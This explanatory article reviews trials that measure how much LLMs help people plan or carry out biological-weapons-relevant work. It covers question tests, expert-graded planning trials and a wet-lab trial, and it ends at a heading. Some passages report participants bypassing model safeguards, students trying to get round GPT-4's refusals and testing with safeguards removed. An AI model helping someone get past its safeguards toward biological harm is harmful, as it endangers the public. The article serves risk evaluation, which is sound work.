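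In the study, ten people with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without LLMs. Another 47 people, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer coding tasks. Most of them did only one task, either with or without LLMs. Participants working with LLMs could use several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4. Those working without LLMs could use the internet but had to avoid AI, including AI summaries in search results. Participants had between 1.5 and 13 hours, depending on the task.

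Novices with LLMs got over 17% of answers right, compared with about 5% for those with the internet only. Their odds of a right answer (the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one) were 4.16 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This odds ratio is larger than the ratio of the two percentages, which is about 3.4. The uplift was about 12 percentage points, and novices with LLMs still got most answers wrong.

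On VCT, novices scored 5.1% without LLMs and 27.7% with them. On SecureBio's test about human pathogens, the scores were 10.4% and 41.3%. Novices with LLMs beat the expert baseline on three of the four tests that had one. On the fourth, a test of basic molecular biology, they scored 25.3% and the experts scored 32.5%.

The comparison with experts favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question on these tests, while the experts had 15 to 30. The comparison between novices with and without LLMs is fairer because both groups had the same time. But all the novice scores on written questions come from the same ten people. Some participants also had experience testing or prompting LLMs, so other beginners might gain less. Participants knew whether they had an LLM, which could have affected how hard they tried.

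Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no indication of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This is worrying for developers, though some participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it, and the safeguards were those of 2025.

### The long virology task

LLMs gave no measurable advantage on the long-form virology test, a six-part design task that participants completed in order. Fifteen people took it. The control group scored 0.582 and the LLM group scored 0.534, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

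Zhang and colleagues suspect that this happened because all participants received the key scientific paper at the start, so they only had to interpret the information, not find it. If so, much of the uplift on the other tests may have come from help with finding information, and a person who already has the right document would gain less from a model.

Other factors could explain this result. The researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions to participants, and models sometimes refused to help. With only fifteen people, the study could have missed a moderate benefit. The result is therefore weak evidence that LLMs do not help with long procedures. But this was the only task in the study on which participants spent up to 13 hours on connected steps, so the large gains on short questions may not carry over to such work.

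### Why users often did worse than the model alone

On two of the four tests below, the best model working alone scored far higher than novices who could consult several models.

| Test | Novices with LLMs | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of the models) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

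Part of the gap comes from comparing with the best model, which researchers identify only after marking the answers. A novice has to choose a model beforehand and may well pick a weaker one. On the pathogen test, where the comparison is with the average model, the gap disappears.

Novices also had trouble deciding which advice to accept. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. But those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so novices seem to have overruled good advice fairly often. On tests that give no partial credit, changing one correct statement makes the whole answer wrong.

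This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's claim that novices cannot judge AI advice, but it weakens the conclusion she draws from it. If a model is usually right, novices can do well by following its advice even though they cannot judge it. They will fail when the model is wrong, as it often was in the laboratory trial that Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed.

Users were also poor judges of how models had helped them. Only 12% rated finding errors as the most useful kind of help, while 35% chose explanations of concepts. But according to an analysis of their written answers, LLMs greatly increased the correction of major errors and had no significant effect on how often participants explained things independently. A second model did this analysis, so its results are less reliable than the scores.

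Participants' confidence and the length of their answers were also poor guides to accuracy. Participants who said they were 100% sure were right about 45% of the time with LLMs and 35% without. Answers written with LLMs were on average 38 words longer and had more numbered steps, but were slightly less clear.

The last row of the table shows the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But a few participants had found some of these questions online, and the team stopped collecting data for this test early. Participants could also use a model that searched the internet, which the models working alone may not have been able to do.

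The gap between users and models could shrink even if the models' knowledge doesn't improve, if people learn to ask better questions or models need less guidance. A model's score alone therefore roughly indicates what a more skilled user might get from it, while the novices' scores show what beginners got in 2025.

### What question tests can rule out

A model that cannot find a planted error or diagnose a described failure is unlikely to be much help to someone whose procedure has failed. Low scores on these tests are therefore reassuring, and for years they were a quick way to show that a model posed little danger. Epoch AI points out that high scores are much more ambiguous.

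Passing a test that nearly every new model passes provides almost no information about a model's ability. As an invented example, suppose that every model able to help a novice substantially would pass a certain test, and that 70% of models without that ability would pass it too. If someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has the ability, a failure lowers that chance to zero, but a pass raises it only to 26%. If just 10% of the models without the ability would pass, a pass would raise the chance to 71%.

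A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get the model to answer. The Gryphon results show how far refusals alone can lower a score, and the safeguards that cause refusals may fail. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound, because better prompts, more time or further training could reveal more ability. A model that scores low on one test may also still help in other ways, such as by suggesting an easier route.

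Passing is weak evidence that a model could help a beginner carry out a procedure, because an expert has already chosen which observations to include in the question and left out hundreds of others. A beginner has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them accurately. Even the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, who had doctorates, thought that finding the right questions was a major part of their problem. Each answer is also marked separately, whereas a person has to get through a whole procedure, with equipment and materials that no answer provides.

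Epoch AI thinks sceptics may exaggerate the importance of physical skill, because virologists do not seem to consider it more important than other obstacles. This is a fair reason not to dismiss the tests altogether. Much of what beginners lack is knowledge that can be put into words, and the best models now match or beat experts on most of these tests of that knowledge.

Some developers have in effect stopped using question tests to argue that their models are harmless to give to beginners. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons. It now mainly assesses whether models can replace or speed up expert researchers. Anthropic treats the models this way as a precaution, and question tests cannot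 show whether its assumption is correct. To find out, researchers have to watch people use the models, first to plan a whole procedure and then to carry one out.

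## Trials in which experts grade written plans

In a planning trial, people write a plan for all or a long stretch of a harmful project, and experts judge whether it would work. Nobody carries out the plans, so researchers can set a dangerous task instead of a harmless substitute.

Researchers write a scenario and a rubric (a detailed marking scheme). They then randomly assign people to a control group with only the internet or to a group that also has an LLM, and give both groups the same amount of time. Experts mark the finished plans, preferably without knowing who had an LLM, and the researchers compare the two groups' average scores.

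These trials measure uplift in a plan's score, which is different from uplift in its chance of success. A plan that scores twice as high as another is not necessarily twice as likely to work, and both may be certain to fail.

### Points and critical errors

Graders can assess a plan's completeness (whether it includes everything it needs), its accuracy (whether what it includes is right) and its number of critical errors, which are mistakes that would each make the whole procedure fail. The plan's score depends heavily on how the graders combine these measures.

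| Plan | Points for every correct step | Points only up to the first error | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 has far too little flour, the rest is right | 90% | 20% | 1 |
| Step 9 has the wrong delivery date, the rest is right | 90% | 80% | 1 |
| Every step is right but thinly described | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The plan with the wrong date scores 90% or 80%, even though its cake would arrive after the wedding. The thin plan scores lower under both rules, yet it is the only one of the three that an experienced baker could follow successfully. Counting critical errors ranks the thin plan first, but averaging that count across plans can also mislead. An average of one critical error per plan could mean that every plan has one, or that half the plans have two and the other half would work.

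A rubric also covers only the prerequisites its writers thought of, so a plan with no critical errors on the rubric could still fail. A plan with a critical error fails if followed as written, but someone who sees it fail may be able to correct it.

### The trials of 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a RAND trial that used models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three people planned a biological attack in one of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two had the internet and a different LLM each. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. The organisers suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who had worked with LLMs.

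Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They submitted initial scores, met for two days to hear the reasons for the highest and lowest ones, and then scored the plans again. Each plan's final score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). This penalizes a plan that is good in only one respect, but a plan with a 9 for one half and a 1 for the other still gets a 3.

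Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and teams with an LLM averaged 3.30. If the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large 64% of the time. No team's plan reached 7, the lowest score labelled satisfactory.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what LLMs could help with at the time, but they say a trial of this size could detect only a change of about one point or more. The published team scores give a 95% confidence interval for the effect from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit from those models, but it does not rule out a modest one. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) objected that RAND had announced that LLMs do not increase the risk of an attack, when the trial had tested only planning.

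Refusals explain part of the result. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to search engines. The other refused less often, but it gave useful information in small pieces that needed checking. One team that was pleased with the second model's answers wrote the lowest-scoring of the twelve plans.

Mouton and colleagues also added three teams with unusual backgrounds to one scenario, all of which had access to an LLM. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or LLMs, and they came last and third from last among the fifteen teams. The third, which was skilled at bypassing models' safeguards but had no experience in biology or operations, came first with a score of 5.24. The researchers attribute its success to careful reading of the scientific literature, and found that its members had hardly relied on the model for the important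 parts of the plan.

The team's first place is slightly doubtful, because only four experts scored its plan, without the formal discussion. Discussion had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average, and a similar cut would have put this team second. Even so, scores differed far more between teams than between the groups with and without an LLM. Walsh says that who is on the team probably matters more than whether it has a chatbot.

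OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, in which people worked alone. The 100 participants were 50 people with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. Each participant did five tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat, and spent roughly 20 to 30 minutes on each.

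Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and based each on a different process and organism so that the answers could not be combined into a usable procedure. This precaution was sensible, but it meant that nobody in the trial wrote a complete plan.

| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy with GPT-4, on a 10-point scale | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Gain in completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Version of GPT-4 | A research version that answered dangerous questions | The standard version, with safeguards |

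OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. That verdict depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI had compared the groups on several measures for each task, so it applied a stricter test to each comparison to limit false positives. Without a correction, 50 independent comparisons with no real effect would have a 92% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy.

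Critics attacked the correction, with some justification. Total accuracy is the obvious measure to test, and OpenAI itself writes that missing a real danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. But picking out one comparison after seeing the results can also produce false alarms. GPT-4 most likely helped the experts slightly.

The gain in completeness is harder to interpret. OpenAI notes that LLMs write at length, while people using a search engine do not record every detail they find, so participants in the control group may have known more than they wrote down. The graders did not know who had used GPT-4, but longer answers may have given them a clue.

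When scoring accuracy, OpenAI gave no points for the later steps in a category if the participant had missed an early one. Walsh complains that someone who got everything right except one early step would then score about the same as someone who got nothing right. The rule makes sense for judging a plan as it stands, since the early mistake would stop the work. It works less well for judging how close someone is to a working plan, because a person with one mistake may need only one more piece of advice.

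### Anthropic's trials

By 2025 the differences were much larger. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
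|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

People with Opus 4 wrote much better plans on average, but none of those plans would have worked as written. Every participant's plan contained errors that Anthropic calls critical failures.

Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic considered it too close to that threshold to rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training, and released it with stronger safeguards as a precaution. This trial could not have shown an uplift of 5 times, because the control group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have meant an uplift of only 4 times.

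Anthropic presents these results as an important update to RAND's because models had improved substantially since 2023. That is probably true, but RAND's teams also had to deal with refusals and had far more time, up to 240 hours of work per team. People who have weeks can find for themselves much of what they would get from a model on the first day. A two-day trial therefore partly measures how much faster people work with a model, and its score might overstate how much an attacker with no deadline would gain.

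A second series of trials used a harder task and better-trained people. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports that participants with doctoral-level expertise had to write a step-by-step protocol for a demanding virology procedure. Deloitte designed the trial and a rubric with 18 possible critical errors. The control scores in this table were calculated from the scores and ratios Anthropic published.

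| Model | Score with the model | Control group's score | Ratio | Difference | Critical errors with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 0.22 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 0.33 | 5.8 |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the ratio between the two groups' scores hardly rose, while the difference between them grew by almost half. Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days instead of two, which helped the control group too and so kept the ratio down. The extra time may also explain some of the improvement among people who had the model.

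Anthropic had said in advance that an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors, would be an important signal. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first threshold and would have passed it if its users had averaged 0.68 instead of 0.67. A difference that small means almost nothing in a trial with human participants. Anthropic calls both thresholds highly conservative, because even one critical error would probably make a protocol unworkable.

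An average of 5.8 errors out of 18 suggests that a working protocol would be rare. If each error were equally likely and independent of the others, about one protocol in 1,100 would have none. Errors probably cluster in the weakest protocols, which would make flawless ones more common. On the same assumptions of equal likelihood and independence, the average would have to fall to about 0.7 before half the protocols were free of critical errors, so a model can make far fewer errors and still produce plans that are nearly all unworkable.

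In 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with a virology protocol trial and a separate trial about a catastrophic scenario. *CB Threat Models*, part of an unofficial summary of the system card, describes the participants as biologists with doctorates but no expertise in weapons. *Section 2* of the same summary reports that people who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in the protocol trial, compared with 6.6 for people who used Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol.

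If the rubric did not change, 4.3 is just below the 4.5 that Anthropic had earlier called an important signal, but luck may have contributed to that result. People using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people using the older Opus 4.5, who averaged 5.6 according to the summary. A newer model is unlikely to be worse at this task, so differences of about one error between trials may be noise.

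In the catastrophic scenario, no participant produced a plan that the graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable, though some plans may have met one of the two conditions. *CB Threat Models* also reports that the model tended to favour complicated approaches over practical ones and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

### Whether experts matter more than novices

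Those weaknesses matter less to someone who can already recognise an impractical plan, so some people who study these trials argue that researchers should worry less about novices and more about experts and partly trained people. A novice lacks nearly all the prerequisites, but a biologist from a neighbouring field may lack only two or three, and a model that supplies them could take that person from certain failure to a fair chance of success.

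Some evidence supports this. In OpenAI's trial, GPT-4 improved experts' accuracy more than three times as much as students'. An expert who questioned Opus 4.5 for Anthropic over two days found some of its ideas credible, and found that it made fewer critical errors than earlier models when an expert user pressed it. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that the model still fell short of the company's threshold for novel weapons.

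The comparison in OpenAI's trial is weaker than it looks because only the experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and OpenAI noticed that students spent a lot of time trying to get around the safeguards. On two of the five tasks, students with GPT-4 did as well as experts without it, which suggests that a model can replace some training, at least for writing plans.

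Anthropic's figures for Opus 4 show the opposite pattern from OpenAI's. Novices in the acquisition trial gained 38 percentage points, while participants in the virology trial gained about 22. The tasks and rubrics were different, so the comparison proves little, but we would expect this gap if experts already know much of what a model can tell them. RAND's best team also had no biologist. Its members were good at finding and understanding papers, which may matter as much as formal training for writing a plan.

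These results do not settle the argument, because comparing average gains in score tends to understate the risk from experts. The largest gains can go to the people who remain furthest from success. A novice whose plan improves from 25% to 63% still fails if critical errors remain, while an expert whose plan improves from 90% to 100% may now have a plan that works.

There are far more novices than experts, so novices could account for more of the additional risk even if a model helps each of them less. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model raises an expert's chance of success from 10% to 20% and a novice's from 0.1% to 0.2%. Both chances double, but the model adds as many expected successes to one expert attempt as to a hundred novice attempts. Experts would then account for most of the additional risk unless novices made more than a hundred times as many attempts. Nobody knows the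 real figures, though Aum's scientists and the man blamed for the anthrax letters were not novices.

The best reason to test experts may be that such trials would give an earlier warning. If a model can fill a specialist's last few gaps before it can guide a beginner through a whole procedure, a trial with novices will miss the first danger. This holds even if novices would eventually do more harm. Experts are harder to study, though, because they vary so much, from recent graduates to virologists with twenty years of experience. Researchers can partly solve this by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and varying the order.

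### How far to trust the grades

Small groups are the most obvious weakness. RAND's trial compared eight plans with four. In Anthropic's acquisition trial, each average came from at most ten people, so one unusually able participant could shift it by several points. Larger trials are expensive. Walsh reports that OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, and the graders' time costs money too.

Graders also cannot check their judgement against what would happen if someone followed the plan. RAND's eight experts mostly agreed before discussing the plans, which suggests they graded consistently, but experts who share a mistaken belief will also agree. Most of the cancer project's protocols needed changes despite expert review, so some plans in which graders find no critical errors would probably fail in practice. Graders could also be too strict, for example by marking down an unfamiliar approach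 that would have worked.

Anthropic acknowledges that a written protocol may poorly predict how the work would go in practice. It is still unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. The result of a planning trial is one input to that model, and the other inputs are also uncertain.

Refusals can make a capable model look harmless in these trials, as they can in question tests. Testing a model without safeguards avoids this problem and shows what someone could get from a stolen model or by defeating the safeguards, but it can overstate the danger of the product most people use. RAND tested only models with safeguards, and Mouton and colleagues say future models without them might be more dangerous.

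Developers keep their rubrics secret because an attacker could use a detailed list of what a plan must contain and which errors would ruin it. The secrecy is justified, but it means outsiders can't tell whether a careful person would need an hour or a year to fix a critical error. They also can't see how changing the rubric affects the scores. Deloitte updated its rubric before the Opus 4 trial and regraded the earlier results for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which gave an uplift of 1.53 times. Anthropic sensibly reported the new figure beside those for its newer models, but outsiders can't check whether the new rubric is better.

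Very few developers run such trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven AI companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic. It omits OpenAI's trial, presumably because the model tested was by then two years old. Deloitte grades the plans in Anthropic's trials, but Anthropic commissions the trials, sets the thresholds and decides what the results mean, and it has an interest in reassuring results. In the one case where its decision is easy to compare with its threshold, Anthropic added safeguards even though the model had scored below the threshold.

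In its review of Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR asks Anthropic to run larger trials with people and to commission independent assessments of the risk. Independent assessors are at a disadvantage, Walsh points out, because non-profit and academic researchers do not automatically get access to unreleased models or to versions that answer dangerous questions. RAND's researchers lacked that access, so they could not distinguish gaps in the models' knowledge from refusals to answer.

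## Laboratory trials with harmless stand-in tasks

Graders can only estimate whether a written plan would work. A more direct test is to put people in a wet lab, where they handle real liquids, cells and chemicals, and compare what they achieve with and without an LLM. Because researchers can't ask volunteers to make a dangerous pathogen, they use stand-in tasks, which are harmless but need similar skills.

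Such trials are rare because they require a laboratory, safety staff and months of work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest so far, which the research non-profit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Earlier hands-on studies had at most ten participants or were brief.

### Goals without protocols

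The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates from the Boston area. All counted as novices, meaning they had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. But they were not typical members of the public. Half came from biological fields and another third from other sciences or engineering. Those who took a test of non-verbal reasoning averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population.

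An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to a control group with only the internet and 77 to a group that also had LLMs. The LLM group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous answers, were off, so refusals should have mattered less than in RAND's planning trial. Before being assigned, everyone had four hours of training in using LLMs.

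Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff gave them goals but no protocols. The goal for one task was to keep human cells alive and multiplying through three rounds of growth. They chose their own materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked, but they couldn't ask staff for technical help, message anyone or post questions online.

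Hong and colleagues call three of the five tasks the core sequence because together they resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic code. For these, participants had to grow human cells, assemble two specified pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and produce a harmless virus that cannot reproduce on its own. The other two tasks were measuring tiny volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

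The trial had strong safeguards against biased scoring. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance. Participants submitted samples under code names, and couriers who took no part in the scoring mixed the two groups' samples together, so the scientists who judged them did not know who had used an LLM. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, provided part of the funding. The researchers consulted it on some aspects of the design, but it had no authority over the design.

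### What the two groups achieved

| Task | Internet only | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Five people in the control group completed the core sequence, compared with four in the LLM group. The LLM group did better on four of the five tasks but worse at assembling DNA, which offset its lead on the others.

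LLMs helped most clearly with growing cells. The success rate was almost 14 percentage points higher with LLMs, just short of statistical significance (*P* = 0.059, against the usual limit of 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with LLMs succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. People with LLMs also succeeded about six days earlier on average, and typically after three attempts instead of four.

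This result calls for slight caution because Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit and give roughly half the *P* value of a test that can detect an effect in either direction. They also did not correct for having tested several tasks, a correction OpenAI had made in its planning trial. But they chose both rules before they knew who was in which group, and the result for growing cells fits the faster times and the smaller number of attempts, so LLMs probably did help with this task.

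More surprisingly, over half of the control group grew the cells. Experts had expected this to be difficult because scientists usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right materials before laboratory work begins. The skills that seemed most tacit were therefore not the ones that stopped most people.

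Multiplying the success rates of separate tasks would have underestimated how many people completed the whole sequence, because success was concentrated in a few capable or persistent people. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so anyone who both assembled the DNA and produced the virus had completed all the tasks. In the control group, 14 people assembled the DNA and 9 produced the virus. If these successes had been independent, about two people would have done both, but five did. In the LLM group, the expected number was also about two, and the actual number was four.

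### What nine completions can and cannot exclude

So few people finished that the result depends on a handful of them. If two more people in the LLM group had finished and one fewer in the control group, the ratio of the LLM group's success rate to the control group's would have risen from 0.79 to 1.48, and the trial would have appeared to show that LLMs help.

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and the interval for the difference runs from a loss of 9.9 percentage points to a gain of 6.9. If LLMs had enabled most novices to make viruses competently, the result would have been far outside both intervals. Hong and colleagues had chosen the trial's size by assuming success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. That gain of 21.6 percentage points is also far outside the interval for the difference, although the ratio of the two rates, about 2.1, is within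 its interval. Specialists who made forecasts for the trial were also too optimistic.

But the intervals include a doubling of the control group's success rate, from 6.6% to about 13%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the completion rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial therefore found no significant uplift, but it doesn't rule out that LLMs helped.

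Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They assumed that LLMs help to a similar degree on related tasks, so the many successes at growing cells add information about tasks that few people completed. They also allowed for differences in participants' overall skill. For a typical task of this kind, they estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability that LLMs help at all is about 86%.

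This is the best single estimate of how much mid-2025 LLMs helped novices with laboratory work, but the researchers chose the analysis only after seeing how few people finished. The estimate also covers only one task, while a dangerous procedure has many. If LLMs multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, they would multiply the chance of completing all three by almost 2.9. For the three core tasks together, though, the statistical model gives only 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35, partly because LLMs gave no visible advantage on the DNA task.

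### Progress short of success

A count of completions doesn't distinguish a person who fails on the last step from one who never starts. Hong and colleagues therefore divided the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. More people with LLMs than without reached every step except the final one in assembling DNA. For each of the four tasks, the probability that LLMs helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

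This is weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin tosses because the results are not independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a small early lead reappears in later steps. The same people also appear in all four tasks. Still, the pattern suggests that LLMs helped novices begin, which makes sense, since a beginner with a goal but no protocol can get a first draft from a model within seconds.

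It is unclear whether getting further in a task leads to success later. Some participants ran out of time, and staff released the RNA task only in the 23rd session. With several more months, the people who were further along might have finished first. They might also have stayed stuck at the same late step, as happened with the DNA task, where LLM users led at every stage except the one that determined success.

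Such results also depend on where researchers set the pass mark. After the trial, the researchers lowered the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original figure, because their own staff could not be expected to produce more with the supplies that participants had. They did this before they knew which group had done better, so the change should not have favoured either. Under the new mark, 14 people with LLMs passed the task, although only 10 had reached its supposedly easier milestone, which measured something different.

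### How people used the models

Participants with LLMs sent an average of 23 prompts a day, and 60% uploaded pictures for a model to examine. But when Hong and colleagues asked which resource had helped most, both groups named YouTube most often. A video can show how a skilled person holds an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which text conveys poorly.

Using LLMs made people less impressed with them. Between the second week and the eighth, people with access to LLMs became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the work had not become more discouraging for one group than for the other.

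Neither the amount of text people exchanged with the models nor the number of pictures they uploaded predicted success at growing cells, though the estimates are too imprecise to exclude a moderate effect. People who were struggling may also have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit of heavier use.

Participants' reasoning ability mattered about as much as access to an LLM. Scoring one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test multiplied the odds of success at growing cells by 1.9, and having an LLM multiplied them by about 1.8. In RAND's planning trial, too, the differences between teams were larger than those between the groups with and without a model. Hong and colleagues found no sign that LLMs helped the stronger or the weaker participants more, but a trial of this size could easily miss such a difference.

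### Why the DNA task went wrong

The first part of the DNA task was desk work. Participants had to identify which of the supplied pieces would give the required result and choose a suitable way to join them. A model with sound knowledge could have done this from the information on the screen, without manual skill or experience.

Nearly everyone with an LLM seemed at first to have got past this stage. Hong and colleagues counted 56 of the 60 who requested any materials as having requested the right ones. By that count, only 12 of the 56 people with the right materials (21%) completed the task. The obvious explanation was that the other 44 lacked laboratory skill.

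Rodriguez and colleagues checked this against the participants' laboratory notebooks. Many people had requested several candidates at once, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. The reanalysis therefore examined what each person used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

| People with LLMs, by how the DNA task ended | First count | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
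| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose the wrong materials | 4 | 27 |
| Chose the right materials but the wrong method | Not counted | 4 |
| Made the right choices but failed afterwards | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Only 29 people, not 56, had a chance of succeeding at the hands-on stage. Since 12 did, the success rate at that stage could be as high as 41%. The number who seem to have failed for lack of practical skill falls from 44 to 17, and the number who failed because of a wrong choice rises from 4 to 31.

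Wrong advice explains many of those choices. The transcripts show that the models often recommended the wrong materials or method, and Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models frequently got this task wrong. Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran the trial, told Hindustan Times that LLMs would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". But a notebook alone doesn't prove that the model was at fault, because the participant might have left out essential information, ignored good advice or never asked. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2025 did badly with poorly written prompts, so some of these errors began with a beginner's question, and a better model might have caught them.

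The 41% is an upper estimate because people who made the right choices were probably more careful or more able than those who didn't. If all 31 people who made a wrong choice would have failed even with correct advice, the success rate among the 60 who started would be 20%. The true rate for an average participant with correct advice probably lies between the two.

Even at the upper estimate, about nine in ten people would fail to complete the core sequence. If all 60 had received correct advice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. A third of the 12 who assembled it completed the core sequence. At the same rate, 25 successes would lead to about eight completions, or 11% of the group, compared with 6.6% of the control group.

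The recoded counts also cover only the people with LLMs, so the 41% has no comparison group and does not measure uplift. Someone would have to recode the control group's notebooks in the same way to learn whether the models made people choose worse than they would have with a search engine, or just didn't help them choose better. The control group had no LLM to give it confident wrong advice, and 18% of its members succeeded, against 16% of those with LLMs. The simplest reading is that the choice was hard for all beginners and that the models of the time did little to make it easier.

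The correction does not necessarily apply to the other tasks either. Rodriguez and colleagues chose this step partly because they expected LLMs to be good at it and because the notebooks made the outcome easy to check. One team member, Nelly Mak, also helped write Jia and colleagues' argument that tacit knowledge is an overrated barrier. Her view does not change what is in the notebooks, but a sceptic might have first studied a step that depends more on manual skill.

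### Newer models

If wrong advice caused many of the failures, newer models should do better. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes that appeared in the transcripts, and depend less on how well the user writes the prompt. The researchers conclude that a new trial could show greater uplift.

This is evidence that the advice has improved, but it doesn't yet show that more people would succeed. A participant with correct advice on materials would still have to do the laboratory work, and 17 of the 29 people who had made the right choices failed at it. But improvements on the worst step matter more than improvements elsewhere, because nobody can complete the sequence without that step. The estimate of 1.42 therefore doesn't establish a limit on what current models can do.

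*BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) is a benchmark in which models design molecular cloning experiments and write the protocols. GPT-6 Astra, the best system tested, passed 27.0% of the protocol tasks. Even with ten attempts at each, it left 14 of the 50 tasks unsolved. In most failures, the plan was nearly right but contained an error that an experienced biologist would have caught by a routine check. Few failures were due to a lack of basic knowledge.

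The low score is consistent with the reanalysis, because Hong and colleagues made their DNA task simpler than real projects. A model can get an easy choice right and still fail to write a complete plan for a harder task. The results suggest that experienced biologists would gain most, because they can catch the remaining error, while a novice is likely to discover it only when the experiment fails. Ten attempts are also of limited use to a user who can't tell which plan is good.

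Nobody appears to have published a hands-on trial of novices using models from 2026, or one that compares trained biologists at the bench with and without an LLM, although planning trials suggest that trained biologists might be the first people to succeed with a model where they would have failed without one. Active Site says it intends to repeat its trial and that the method could be extended to other groups, such as doctoral students.

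### The Los Alamos pilot

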